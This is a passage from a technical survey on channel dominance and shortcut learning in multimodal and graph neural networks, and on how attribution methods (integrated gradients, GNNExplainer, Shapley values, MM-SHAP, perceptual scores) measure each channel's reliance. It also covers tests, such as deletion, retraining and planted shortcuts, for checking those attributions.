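A small gradient explains why a weaker encoder stops improving, but not why it should get worse. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBalance*, report that it can get worse. They describe weaker channels that are healthy early in training and lose useful structure later, as the network comes to depend more on the dominant channel. They judge health by two properties of the encoder's outputs. The first is the number of directions in which examples of the same class vary, which they compute from the matrix $\Sigma$ of variances and covariances within classes:

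$$D = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

If the variation is spread equally over four directions, $D$ is 4. If one direction holds 97% of it and three others hold 1% each, $D$ is about 1.06. The second property, class separability, is the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within classes. $D$ does not determine how well an encoder separates the classes. Xiong and colleagues use the term collapse only when both $D$ and class separability have fallen relative to an earlier state of the same encoder.

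Their evidence for the full pattern is mixed. On CREMA-D, ordinary joint training reduced the number of directions in the weaker channel and kept it low. Class separability improved modestly over the same training run instead of falling, so the result does not meet their definition of collapse.

The method that Xiong and colleagues built on this idea provides further evidence. It monitors both properties and repairs the weaker channel only when each has dropped below 70% of its typical value in the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The repair was active in a minority of training steps, so both properties did sometimes fall together. When Xiong and colleagues removed the monitor but kept the repair, accuracy on CREMA-D dropped from 87.3% to 70.9%. We would expect this drop if the weaker channel is healthy at first and repairing it early harms it, although repairing too often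 could also do harm for other reasons. If late deterioration is common, methods that only enlarge the weaker channel's gradient may come too late to help, and a measurement early in training will miss the problem.

### When dominance is the best fit to the training data

Even a network that has fully learned both channels may still follow the same one whenever they conflict. The logistic model follows the edge signal both after the first step and at the end of training. Between those two points, its confidence on conflict examples falls from 98% to 77%, but its accuracy on the shifted test set stays at 50%. The node channel's lag explains the excess confidence, but the shortcut itself comes from the training data.

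Experiments that seem to show a channel being starved can contain the same ambiguity. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data, 80% of the other part and 10% of the test data. The labels were noisy, so the shape of the digit could predict at most 75% of them. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test set. A network trained on grayscale images scored 73.0% on the test set, so shape was clearly learnable. But if the two parts of the training data are equally large, colour is right in 85% of it, and the best predictor follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. A network that always followed colour would score 10% on the test set.

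Two further results do point to a fault in training. A predictor that used only colour and shape could score at most 85% on the training data, so the network must have memorised some noisy labels. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, the network was almost completely confident, although colour alone justifies about 85% confidence.

Wu and colleagues' digits are a clearer example of networks neglecting a channel, because the grayscale images identify the digit almost perfectly in both training and testing. A network that followed the grayscale channel would have done just as well in training, yet the jointly trained networks scored 45.3%. Of the two experiments, this is the only one where the networks could have avoided the shortcut by making better use of the same training data.

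## How attribution divides a prediction among channels

To find out whether a trained network neglects a channel, researchers need to measure how much each channel contributes to the network's output. An attribution method assigns a number to each individual input, such as one feature of one node or one word of a question. Turning these numbers into a measure for a whole channel takes several more steps, and the choices made in those steps can change which channel appears dominant.

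### From single inputs to an attribution share

Let $a_i(x)$ be the attribution of input $i$ for example $x$. The usual procedure takes the absolute value of each attribution, adds up these values within each channel, divides by the total over all channels, and averages over the $N$ examples:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{\sum_{i \in c} |a_i(x)|}{\sum_j |a_j(x)|}$$

The result $s_c$ is the attribution share of channel $c$. In the two-channel example, the output is $f = w_e x_e + w_n x_n$, so each signal's natural attribution is its own term in the sum. The edge channel's share therefore equals its influence on log-odds from the previous section, which was 92% after the first training step (4.05 against 0.35) and 63% at the training optimum (2.94 against 1.73).

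Without absolute values, each channel's contribution would average zero over the dataset, because it is positive in half of the examples and negative in the other half. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation, but the contributions then no longer add up to the output. In a conflict example after the first step, the edge signal might contribute +4.05 and the node signal −0.35. The output is then 3.70, while the absolute values total 4.40. The share therefore measures the size of a channel's contribution but not its sign.

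Summing absolute attributions within a channel favours channels with many inputs. If the node channel also contained 1,000 irrelevant inputs, each shifting the output up or down at random by 0.004, most of the shifts would cancel, and together they would typically move the output by only about 0.13. But their absolute values would add 4.00 to the node channel's total, reducing the edge channel's share after the first step from 92% to 48%.

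Taking the mean within each channel instead of the sum has the opposite fault. The node channel's mean attribution would be about 0.004 and the edge channel's 4.05, raising the edge channel's share to 99.9%. The mean also depends on how many inputs a channel's signal is split across. If ten identical inputs carried the edge signal and each contributed a tenth of its effect, the channel's sum would stay at 4.05 but its mean would drop to 0.405. Comparing channels is safest when they have similar numbers of inputs.

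### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, gradient times input gives exactly the terms used above. For other models, it reflects only the slope at the actual input, which can be close to zero even when the input has a large effect on the output. Suppose the network passed the edge signal through a saturating function, so that it contributed $4.05\tanh(x_e)$ to the output. At $x_e = 3$ the slope is only 0.04, and gradient times input gives 0.12. The edge channel's share would drop to 26%, although setting the edge signal to zero would still change the output by about 4.

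Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zero, the saturating edge signal gets an attribution of 4.03, and its share is again 92%.

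The baseline represents an absent input, and a poor choice can distort the shares. In the two-channel example, the baseline of zero lies midway between the two values of each signal. If a researcher instead used −3 as the baseline for the edge signal, examples with an edge signal of −3 would get an edge attribution of zero, and examples with +3 would get 8.10. The average edge share after the first step would be 48%, although the model is the same.

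In a graph, the baseline has to cover several channels. In *Explainable Multilayer Graph Neural Network for cancer gene prediction*, Chatzianastasis, Vazirgiannis and Zhang (2023) applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts cancer genes from six networks of protein interactions. For the node features, they used a baseline of zero and left the edges in place. For the edges, they kept the node features fixed and raised the edge weights from 0 to 1. They call this an analysis of edge features, but the weights represent the connections between a gene's six representations and a summary node. The attributions thus indicate which of the six interaction networks matters for each gene.

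Edge features need a baseline that leaves the edge in place but makes its content uninformative. Zero can work for a feature that marks whether some property is present, such as a double bond. It is a poor choice for the distance between two atoms, because a distance of zero would put both atoms at the same point. The average distance in the training data would be more neutral.

Running attribution separately for node features and edges does not validly divide a prediction between the two channels. If a message multiplies an edge weight of 1 by a node feature of 2, removing either one reduces the message to zero, so each run attributes the full output of 2 to its own channel, and the total is 4. If one path raises both from zero at the same time, each gets 1 and completeness holds. Chatzianastasis and colleagues also divide each gene's edge attributions by their maximum, which puts them on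 a different scale from the node attributions.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses integrated gradients to check which node features a graph network relies on for each class. For each class, the method selects ten nodes whose internal representations are far apart, integrates gradients from a zero baseline in 50 steps, averages the absolute attributions over the ten nodes, and ranks the features by that average. To test the method, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, then trained a new network. The artificial feature ranked first for its class in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and second or third in the other two.

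This is good evidence that the ranking can reveal a strong shortcut, but weaker evidence that it improves on simple counting, because the artificial feature was frequent in its class by design. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that ranking features by frequency would also have found it, although that could not show that the network uses the feature. The feature also appeared in the ranking of at least one other class in every test, so a high rank does not identify the class the feature stands for.

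Sahoo and Mishra also compared integrated gradients with gradient times input on 12 combinations, by measuring how much accuracy remained when the network received only the top-ranked features. Integrated gradients did better on nine and equally well on three. Some differences were large (0.794 against 0.364 in one case), but each comparison used a single training run. Zero is a natural baseline for their word features because it means a word is absent. Its meaning is less clear for dense features, which Sahoo and Mishra suggest may explain weaker results on some product and Wikipedia graphs.

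*GRAFT* also claims that a class's averaged attributions add up to the average difference between the output and the baseline output. Because the method averages absolute values, this holds only if no attribution is negative. It ranks only node features, so it does not show how much a network relies on edge features or connections.

### GNNExplainer and edge gradients

GNNExplainer, one of the earliest explanation methods for graph networks, learns which edges a prediction needs. The trained network stays fixed, and each edge $(i,j)$ receives a mask weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the objective that gradient descent minimises over the set $\Omega$ of all mask weights:

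$$\mathrm{CE}\big(Y_v,\ \Phi(v; G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha \lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the original prediction $Y_v$ for node $v$ and the network's output $\Phi$ on the masked graph. The second term penalises the total size of the mask, and the third is an entropy that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final mask weights are the attributions.

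He and colleagues proved that, leaving the two penalties aside, these weights largely follow the sign of a gradient. The best value of $\omega_{ij}$ is 1 if increasing it from 0 to 1 always raises the output for the predicted class, and 0 if increasing it always lowers that output. How strongly the edge affects the output makes no difference.

This makes mask weights unsuitable for comparing channel strength. Suppose we multiply each signal in the two-channel example by its own mask weight, without penalties. When the signals agree, both support the prediction, so both weights go to 1 and the edge channel's share is 50%. When they conflict, the node weight goes to 0 and the edge channel's share is 100%. The edge channel's average share over the training data is 59% both after the first step and at the optimum, although the ratio between the two contributions falls from almost twelve to less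 than two.

He and colleagues trained a one-layer network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's edge mask matched the positive gradients almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical proportions). The mask was zero both for edges that counted against the prediction and for irrelevant ones. When the researchers ran GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target, it identified the opposing edges. Subtracting the second mask from the first recovered the original gradients with a similarity of 0.974.

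The theorem requires the gradient to keep its sign as the mask weight changes. On real data, most edges met this condition when the network classified single nodes, but almost none did when it classified whole graphs. The masks still resembled the positive gradients in many of these networks, so the gradient's sign seems to be a useful approximation even where the theorem doesn't apply.

He and colleagues also connect gradients to occlusion, which removes one edge and records the change in the output:

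$$\mathrm{Occ}(i,j) = \Phi(v; G) - \Phi(v; G \setminus (i,j))$$

An edge that is present has a weight of 1, so its gradient equals its gradient times input. The two-channel model has one linear layer, so gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero and occlusion all give the same result, including the same share for the edge channel.

With more layers, the gradient and occlusion can differ even if the network is linear. A message may cross the same edge in two rounds, so part of the output depends on the square of that edge's weight, $\omega^2$. For that part, the gradient at $\omega = 1$ is twice the change that occlusion measures. He and colleagues show that the two agree again if each edge has a separate weight in each round. Their theory covers connections but not edge features.

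### Shapley values over edges

Like any test that suppresses one input at a time, occlusion can miss reliance on duplicate inputs. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by removing inputs in every possible combination. Each input is a player, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$ among $n$ players is

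$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ joins, over all orders in which the players could join. The players' values add up to the difference between the output with all players and the output with none. If two players are duplicate inputs, so that the first to join raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing, each has a Shapley value of one half.

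The number of predictions needed for an exact calculation doubles with each additional player, so methods for graphs use samples. EdgeSHAPer treats edges as players and samples the change each edge makes to the prediction. Akkas and Azad (2024) point out in *GNNShap* that each sampled change needs two predictions, and that the method must repeat the process for each edge.

GNNShap estimates all the values together. It draws random sets of edges, records the network's prediction for each set, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the edges present. If each row of the matrix $M$ marks the edges in one set, $W$ holds the weights of the sets and $\hat{y}$ the predictions, the estimated Shapley values are

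$$\phi = (M^{\top} W M)^{-1} M^{\top} W \hat{y}$$

The earlier method GraphSVX drew mainly very small and very large sets. GNNShap draws sets of every size, and the number of sets of size $|S|$ is proportional to $(n-1)/(|S|(n-|S|))$, where $n$ is the number of edges. With 30 edges, it draws about eight times as many sets of one edge as sets of fifteen. It also leaves out edges whose messages cannot reach the target node within the network's layers, which removed an average of 78 edges per node in a citation network. Akkas and Azad report better explanations than earlier methods in much less time, but they do not guarantee how close the estimates are to the true Shapley values.

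Removing an edge removes the entire message that would have crossed it, including the neighbour's node features and the edge's own features. The sum of Shapley values over all edges therefore combines the effects of three channels. The individual values can show which edges matter for a prediction, but their sum does not measure the edge-feature channel's share.

### MM-SHAP and the perceptual score

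Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure how much models that process images and text rely on each channel. The players were pieces of text and rectangular patches of the image. To remove a player, they replaced a piece of text with a neutral symbol or set a patch's pixels to zero. For $p$ players, they estimated the Shapley values from $2p+1$ random sets of players. They took the absolute values and computed each channel's share as described above.

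They divide the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer, which reduces the bias of the sum towards the channel with more inputs. They justify averaging the shares over a dataset by the additivity of Shapley values, but additivity does not carry over to ratios of absolute values. The average is still a reasonable summary, provided that readers know it weights all examples equally, regardless of their total attribution.

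MM-SHAP divides the model's output, such as the probability that a caption matches an image, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. In the two-channel example, using the probability instead of the log-odds changes the edge channel's share only slightly, to 91% after the first step and 61% at the optimum.

The *perceptual score* instead measures how much accuracy depends on a channel. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, shuffle one channel among the test examples, so that a question might come with the image from another question. They record the loss of accuracy and divide it by a normalising constant $Z$:

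$$P(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\text{all channels}) - \mathrm{Acc}(m \text{ shuffled})\big]$$

Wu and colleagues' conditional utilisation rate also measures a relative loss of accuracy, but it replaces the other channel's information with its average. Shuffling has the advantage of always using a real input as the replacement, without having to choose a baseline.

Gat and colleagues offer two normalising constants. One is the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer, which allows comparisons between tasks. The other is the model's own accuracy, which separates reliance on a channel from overall ability. The choice can change which model appears to rely more on a channel. On the question-answering dataset VQA 2.0, LXMERT scored 69.0% and lost 32.5 points when the images were shuffled. LMH, a model designed to rely less on patterns in the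 questions, scored 54.3% and lost 26.4 points. Dividing the loss by the first constant gives LXMERT the higher image score (47.4 against 38.5), but dividing by the second puts LMH slightly ahead (48.6 against 47.2).

In the two-channel example, shuffling the edge signal lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%, while shuffling the node signal leaves accuracy unchanged. The perceptual scores before normalisation are therefore 0.45 for the edge signal and 0 for the node signal. These scores correctly show that the edge signal determines the decisions, but they don't measure the node signal's effect on confidence.

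*SHAPE* (2022) raises the further problem that shuffling a channel breaks its link to the rest of the example, so the test uses a different data distribution. The replacement may come from an example with the same label or a different one. According to *SHAPE*, these two cases can affect the score in opposite directions and cancel out, which the overall score would not show.

Parcalabescu and Frank object to any measure based on accuracy. A model may use an image and still answer wrongly, in which case removing the image does not lower accuracy. The problem is especially clear when the task is to detect whether an image and a caption match. If a model correctly rejects a picture of a dog paired with a caption about a cat, it will probably also reject the same caption paired with a random picture. Its accuracy stays the same even though it had to use the image.

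The shifted test set in the two-channel example shows the same weakness. The edge-following model is 50% accurate there both before and after a researcher shuffles the edge signal. The perceptual score is zero for both channels, although shuffling the edge signal changes half of the model's decisions.

### Shapley values over whole channels

Shapley values can also treat each channel as a single player, which removes the problem of unequal numbers of inputs. Xu and colleagues use this approach to compare balancing methods. They give the trained network every subset $A$ of the channels, mask the others, and use the resulting accuracy as the value $v(A)$. With two channels there are only two orders in which they can join, and the first channel's Shapley value is

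$$\phi^1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

In the two-channel example, masking a signal means setting it to zero. The model is 50% accurate with no signal, 95% with the edge signal alone, 85% with the node signal alone and 95% with both. Adding the edge signal raises accuracy by 0.45 when the node signal is masked and by 0.10 when it is present, so the edge channel's value is the average, 0.275. Adding the node signal raises accuracy by 0.35 when the edge signal is masked and by zero when it is present, so the node channel's value is 0.175. The two values sum to 0.45, the full model's accuracy above chance. They are the same after the first step and at the optimum, because the model makes the same decisions at both points for each subset of signals.

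Xu and colleagues define imbalance as the absolute difference between the two values, $\mathcal{I} = |\phi^1 - \phi^2|$. For three channels, they average the absolute differences over the three pairs. An imbalance of zero means all channels contribute equally.

For two channels, the formula simplifies. When we subtract one Shapley value from the other, the terms for no channels and for both channels cancel, which leaves

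$$\mathcal{I} = |v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})|$$

The imbalance is therefore the difference between the network's accuracy with one channel alone and its accuracy with the other alone. In the example this is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. How the network behaves when it receives both channels does not affect this number. The imbalance can be zero even if the network always follows the same channel when the two conflict, as long as each channel gives the same accuracy alone.

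### Why valid measures disagree

Applied to the same model, the measures give very different pictures of the edge channel:

| Measure | After the first step | At the optimum | At the optimum, shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution share (log-odds) | 92% | 63% | 63% |
| Edge share of learned mask, no penalties | 59% | 59% | 75% |
| Channel Shapley values for accuracy, edge and node | 0.275 and 0.175 | 0.275 and 0.175 | −0.175 and 0.175 |
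| Perceptual scores before normalisation, edge and node | 0.45 and 0 | 0.45 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The attribution share and the channel Shapley values disagree because the attribution share divides the size of the output, while the Shapley values divide accuracy. Between the first step and the optimum, the node signal's contribution to the log-odds grows from 0.35 to 1.73, which changes the model's confidence and therefore the attribution share. The node signal still never outweighs the edge signal, so accuracy and the Shapley values computed from it stay the same.

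The Shapley calculation itself does not cause the disagreement. If we use log-odds instead of accuracy as the value $v$, the channel Shapley values after the first step have magnitudes of 4.05 and 0.35, which again gives the edge channel a 92% share.

Under shift, the attribution share stays at 63% because the model still responds to its inputs in the same way. The edge channel's Shapley value for accuracy becomes negative, since adding the edge signal to the node signal lowers accuracy from 85% to 50%. The attribution share therefore shows what the model responds to, but finding out whether a channel helps on a particular test set requires a measure based on accuracy.

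A channel can have the larger Shapley value for accuracy even when the model ignores it in every conflict. Suppose the signals swap sizes, as in the earlier variant of the example, so that the model follows the node signal after the first step. The edge channel's attribution share is then only 12.5%, and shuffling the edge signal does not change accuracy. But its Shapley value is 0.225, against 0.125 for the node channel, because the model can use the edge signal to reach 95% accuracy when the node signal is masked, and this hypothetical case gets half the weight in the Shapley value.

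In real models, a channel's share can stay stable while accuracy changes, so a stable share is not evidence that the model uses its channels well. Parcalabescu and Frank tested whether LXMERT prefers a correct caption to one with a wrong number. When the wrong captions contained small numbers, which are more common in training data, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but the text share only fell from 47.3% to 46.4%.

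Researchers also drew opposite conclusions about LXMERT. Gat and colleagues found that it relied more on text, losing 41.6 points of accuracy when they shuffled the questions and 32.5 when they shuffled the images. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as more visual, citing a text share of 41.9%. That figure comes from matching images with captions, whereas Gat and colleagues tested question answering, for which MM-SHAP gives a text share of 51.5%. Converting the two accuracy losses into shares gives 56% for text, so much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different tasks. The remaining difference of about five points is smaller than the typical variation of MM-SHAP between examples, which is around 12 points. Separate tests are needed to determine whether either attribution is faithful to how the model works.

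## Testing whether an attribution shows real reliance

A channel can have a high attribution share even when the model's decisions do not depend on it. At the training optimum of the two-channel example, the edge channel has a 63% share and the node channel has 37%, yet the model follows the edge signal in every conflict example.

A channel can even have most of the attribution without affecting any decisions. With the 1,000 irrelevant inputs from the previous section, the node channel's absolute attributions would add up to 5.73 at the optimum and the edge channel's to 2.94, so the node channel would have 66% of the total. But those 1,000 inputs together typically move the output by only 0.13, and reversing the decision in a conflict example would take a shift of 1.21.

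### Deleting, replacing and shuffling a channel

The most direct check is to remove a channel and see what changes. Researchers do this in several ways, which give different results for the same model. As in the previous section, setting the edge signal to zero lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%, while shuffling the signal lowers it to 50%.

Researchers can also replace the edge signal with a value that fits the rest of the example. The edge and node signals have the same sign in 81.5% of the training data, so the replacement takes the node signal's sign with that probability. Accuracy then falls to 72%.

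| Treatment of the edge signal | Accuracy afterwards | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 85% | 18.5% |
| Replaced with a plausible value | 72% | 30% |
| Shuffled between examples | 50% | 50% |

None of these treatments changes a decision when applied to the node signal, so they all indicate that the model relies on the edge signal. Their estimates of how much it does so differ because the model uses the node signal when the edge signal is deleted, but follows the misleading edge signals that shuffling introduces.

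Deletion can also give the model an input it has never seen. The node signal is always +1 or −1 in the data, and nothing in training determines what a network does at zero. Suppose a second model adds the term $5(1 - x_n^2)$ to its output. This term is zero on every real example, so both models have the same outputs and training loss. But if a researcher deletes the node signal by setting it to zero, the term adds 5 to every output, so the second model always predicts +1 and its accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. The researcher would conclude that the node channel contributes 45 points of accuracy, although it never changes a decision on real data.

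Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would lead to the same mistake, because its path passes through the same unseen values. The edge channel's share would be 39% in the second model and 63% in the first. A deletion test therefore only weakly confirms an attribution when both use zero for an absent input.

Shuffling uses only real values, but it can combine them in impossible ways, such as a double bond to a hydrogen atom. Plausible replacement avoids such combinations, but it can fail completely when the signals are redundant. If the node signal is an exact copy of the edge signal's sign, the only plausible replacement for the edge signal is its actual value. The test would then show no reliance even for a model that uses only the edge signal, whereas shuffling would lower that model's accuracy to 50%.

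If a model averages the two copies, deletion can reveal its reliance on them only if the researcher also deletes both together.

### Conflict examples and graded weights

Researchers can test reliance without altering any inputs by collecting conflict examples, which are real cases where the channels point to different labels, and counting how often the model follows each channel. The sample has to be large enough to support the claim. If a model follows the edge signal in all of 100 conflict examples, it might still follow the node signal in up to about 3% of such cases (at 95% confidence).

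Duplicate channels provide no conflict examples. In a balanced exclusive-or task, neither signal predicts the label on its own, so conflict is undefined. The count also ignores how close each decision was. In the two-channel example, it is 100% for the edge signal both after the first training step and at the optimum.

Weakening one channel until the decision changes would show the margin. After the first step, the edge signal has to fall below 9% of its normal size before the node signal determines the decision when the two conflict. At the optimum, it only has to fall below 59%. But the model has never seen these reduced signals either.

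Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, show how serious this problem can be. They trained a graph convolutional network on BA-2motifs, a synthetic dataset in which each graph has a random base and an attached house or cycle motif that determines the label. Every edge had a weight of 1 during training. When the researchers then varied the weights of the motif edges and the base edges separately, accuracy was high only where both weights were close to 1. In one case, weights of 0.9 for the motif and 0.3 for the base made the network misclassify a graph it had previously classified correctly, although the motif was almost intact.

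Accuracy also fell when only the motif edges kept high weights. The map cannot show whether this happened because the network relied on the base graph or because the input was unfamiliar.

Preserved accuracy is easier to interpret. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, the network could stay accurate when the edges that should explain the label had low weights and the others had high weights. It could therefore predict the label without relying on the explanatory edges. Chen and colleagues suggest that it used spurious background structure. However, changing edge weights does not change the atom types, which are node features, so the network may have used those instead.

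Their remedy, STORE, is to explain a substitute network. An explainer selects important edges, and the substitute trains on both the original graphs and copies in which the selected edges have higher weights than the rest. They scored each explanation by how well it ranked the known explanatory edges above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PGExplainer trains a small network to produce edge masks. On MUTAG, its average score over ten runs rose from 0.53 to 0.77, while GNNExplainer's score rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

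This substitution is risky when looking for shortcuts, because the extra training can change which edges the network relies on. Chen and colleagues prove that both networks share the same explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy, each graph has a unique explanation, and certain other conditions hold. Duplicate channels violate the uniqueness condition, because either channel would explain the label.

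### Comparing marked edges with random edges

A random baseline controls for part of the disturbance that deletion causes. If deleting any edges confuses a network, deleting random ones will too, so only the difference counts in favour of the attribution. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, made this comparison for eight graph models on eight datasets, where the task was to classify nodes. They scored the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by how strongly the predicted class's output $z$ responds to the features of both nodes:

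$$S_{(u,v)} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_u} \right\rVert + \left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_v} \right\rVert$$

They then deleted the top 10% of edges within two steps of the target node and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, $F^+$. They also kept only these edges, deleted the rest, and recorded the drop $F^-$. A good attribution has a large $F^+$ and a small $F^-$, which the following score combines:

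$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,F^+(1 - F^-)}{F^+ + (1 - F^-)}$$

If removing the marked edges lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and keeping only those edges lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, the score is 0.72. Guo and colleagues subtracted the score for random edges and multiplied the difference by 100. The result averaged 31.3 for GFT and 24.3 for GIT, two models pretrained on graphs from several domains, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE, an ordinary message-passing network. The other five models averaged 14 or less.

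Guo and colleagues conclude that edge saliency consistently beats random edges in only a few models. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that large advantages over random edges were rare but smaller ones were common. Even UniGraph2, one of the lower-scoring models, had an average lift of 9.6.

Lift depends on both the quality of the attribution and how much the model uses edges, so a low lift does not necessarily mean that the attribution is wrong. If a model classifies a node mainly from the node's own features, deleting edges barely changes the output, and both $F^+$ and the lift are close to zero for any choice of edges.

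The edge saliency also comes entirely from gradients on node features, so an edge between two influential nodes gets a high score even if the message that crosses it has no effect. These results are evidence about finding important connections but do not show how much a model relies on edge features.

### Retraining on the edges marked important

Retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs by including the altered graphs in the training data. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, adapted this method from image models to graphs. They ranked the edges of each training graph with an attribution method, kept only a top fraction such as 10% or 30%, and trained a new network from scratch on what remained. They measured its accuracy on the unaltered test graphs. If accuracy is high, the edges they kept predict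 the label.

They also retrained on the lowest-ranked edges, where high accuracy means that the attribution missed predictive edges. The results for Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with their gradients, show why both versions are needed. On BA-2motifs, accuracy was high after retraining on either Grad-CAM's top-ranked or its bottom-ranked edges. Grad-CAM had ranked only one of the two motifs highly, which is enough to tell the two classes apart, and the other motif was among the lowest-ranked edges.

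Rezaei and colleagues tested four attribution methods and random edge scores on five datasets, using two types of network. GNNExplainer did about as well as random scores in most settings. On BA-2motifs, PGExplainer identified both motifs for one type of network, but did no better than random after the researchers added a third class. The rankings changed with the dataset, the network and the fraction of edges kept, so the researchers advise against using the test as a general benchmark.

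The GNNExplainer result fits the theorem of He and colleagues, described earlier. If mask weights approach 1 for every edge that supports a prediction, however weakly, the ranking of those edges is largely arbitrary. Keeping the top 10% is then close to picking supporting edges at random.

Rezaei and colleagues also warn that a retrained network's failure is inconclusive, because it could result from optimisation problems or from training on reduced graphs and testing on complete ones. This caveat applies to GNNExplainer's poor results. On BA-2motifs, however, networks could learn from small subgraphs that other methods selected, so GNNExplainer's choice of edges is the more likely explanation there.

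Node features can make a set of edges look more predictive than it is. When the researchers removed most edges from the MUTAG graphs, accuracy was 65% if they kept the isolated atoms and 17% if they removed them too. On ENZYME, a dataset of protein structures, the corresponding drop was from 85% to 65%. The 17% on MUTAG is far below chance for a task with two classes, so the retrained network was systematically wrong, not just short of information. This supports the warning about failed retraining.

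Successful retraining shows that the marked inputs are informative, but not that the original model used them. In the two-channel example, a new model trained on the node signal alone would be 85% accurate, although that signal never determines the original model's output when the channels conflict. Rezaei and colleagues found a similar gap when they used Grad-CAM to mark edges for one type of network and then trained new networks on those edges. A different type of network did much better than a new network of the original type.

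### Planting a known shortcut

In most of these tests, nobody knows in advance which inputs the model uses. Planting a shortcut gives a known answer, but only if the model learns to rely on it. For example, Sahoo and Mishra planted an artificial node feature, which usually ranked first for its class. Their test shows whether a method detects a cue that is present, but testing for false alarms also requires models that don't rely on the cue.

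Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, used such controls to test measures of how similar models' internal representations are. They planted features that leaked the label in the training data of graph, language and image models. One group of five models received leaks that were always correct, another received random ones, and further groups received leaks that were correct in a fixed percentage of cases. The researchers then compared all the models' representations on a test set with random leaks. A good measure should rate two models as more alike if they come from the same group.

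Half of the 24 similarity measures separated the groups perfectly for GraphSAGE networks on the Flickr graph. For BERT, a language model, on film reviews, none scored above 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A measure that detects a planted shortcut in one kind of network may therefore fail to detect one in another. Similarity measures can show that two models differ but not which input each relies on, so these scores do not evaluate attribution methods. The same design would be a good test of attribution methods, however, because a reliable method should give the planted feature more weight as the leak becomes more accurate and little weight when the leak is random. Klabunde and colleagues also checked validation performance to confirm that the models behaved as intended.

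Passing a test of this kind would still not justify inferring from attribution how a model makes its decisions. Suppose a planted cue replaced the edge signal in the two-channel example, and the model learned the best predictor each time. If the cue agreed with the label in 84% of cases, its attribution share would be 49%. At 86% agreement, its share would be 51%. The attribution would correctly track the cue's weight, but when the two channels conflicted, the cue would decide none of the cases at 84% agreement and all of them at 86%.

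### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In a planted test, the investigator knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in image datasets, confirmed that models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know about the artefact. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not.

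*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts even when people cannot see the cues. OSCAR looks for shortcuts linked to a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex in a model that diagnoses disease. It compares the examined model with a baseline, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and with a model that predicts the attribute. For each model, OSCAR divides the attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions of each image by mean attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. If the examined model uses a shortcut linked to sex, its ranking should resemble that of the model that predicts sex.

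Some resemblance may be harmless, because a disease and a patient's sex can both affect the same part of an image. OSCAR therefore also computes partial correlations, which account for what the rankings share with the baseline. For the examined model $T$, the attribute model $A$ and the baseline $B$, the standard formula is

$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}$$

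With correlations of $r_{TA} = 0.6$, $r_{TB} = 0.7$ and $r_{AB} = 0.5$, for example, the partial correlation is 0.40.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations were stable across random seeds and different ways of dividing the images, and they changed with the strength of the link between attribute and label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the identified regions at test time also improved accuracy in the worst-performing group. This improvement is stronger evidence of reliance than the correlations, because it comes from changing the inputs.

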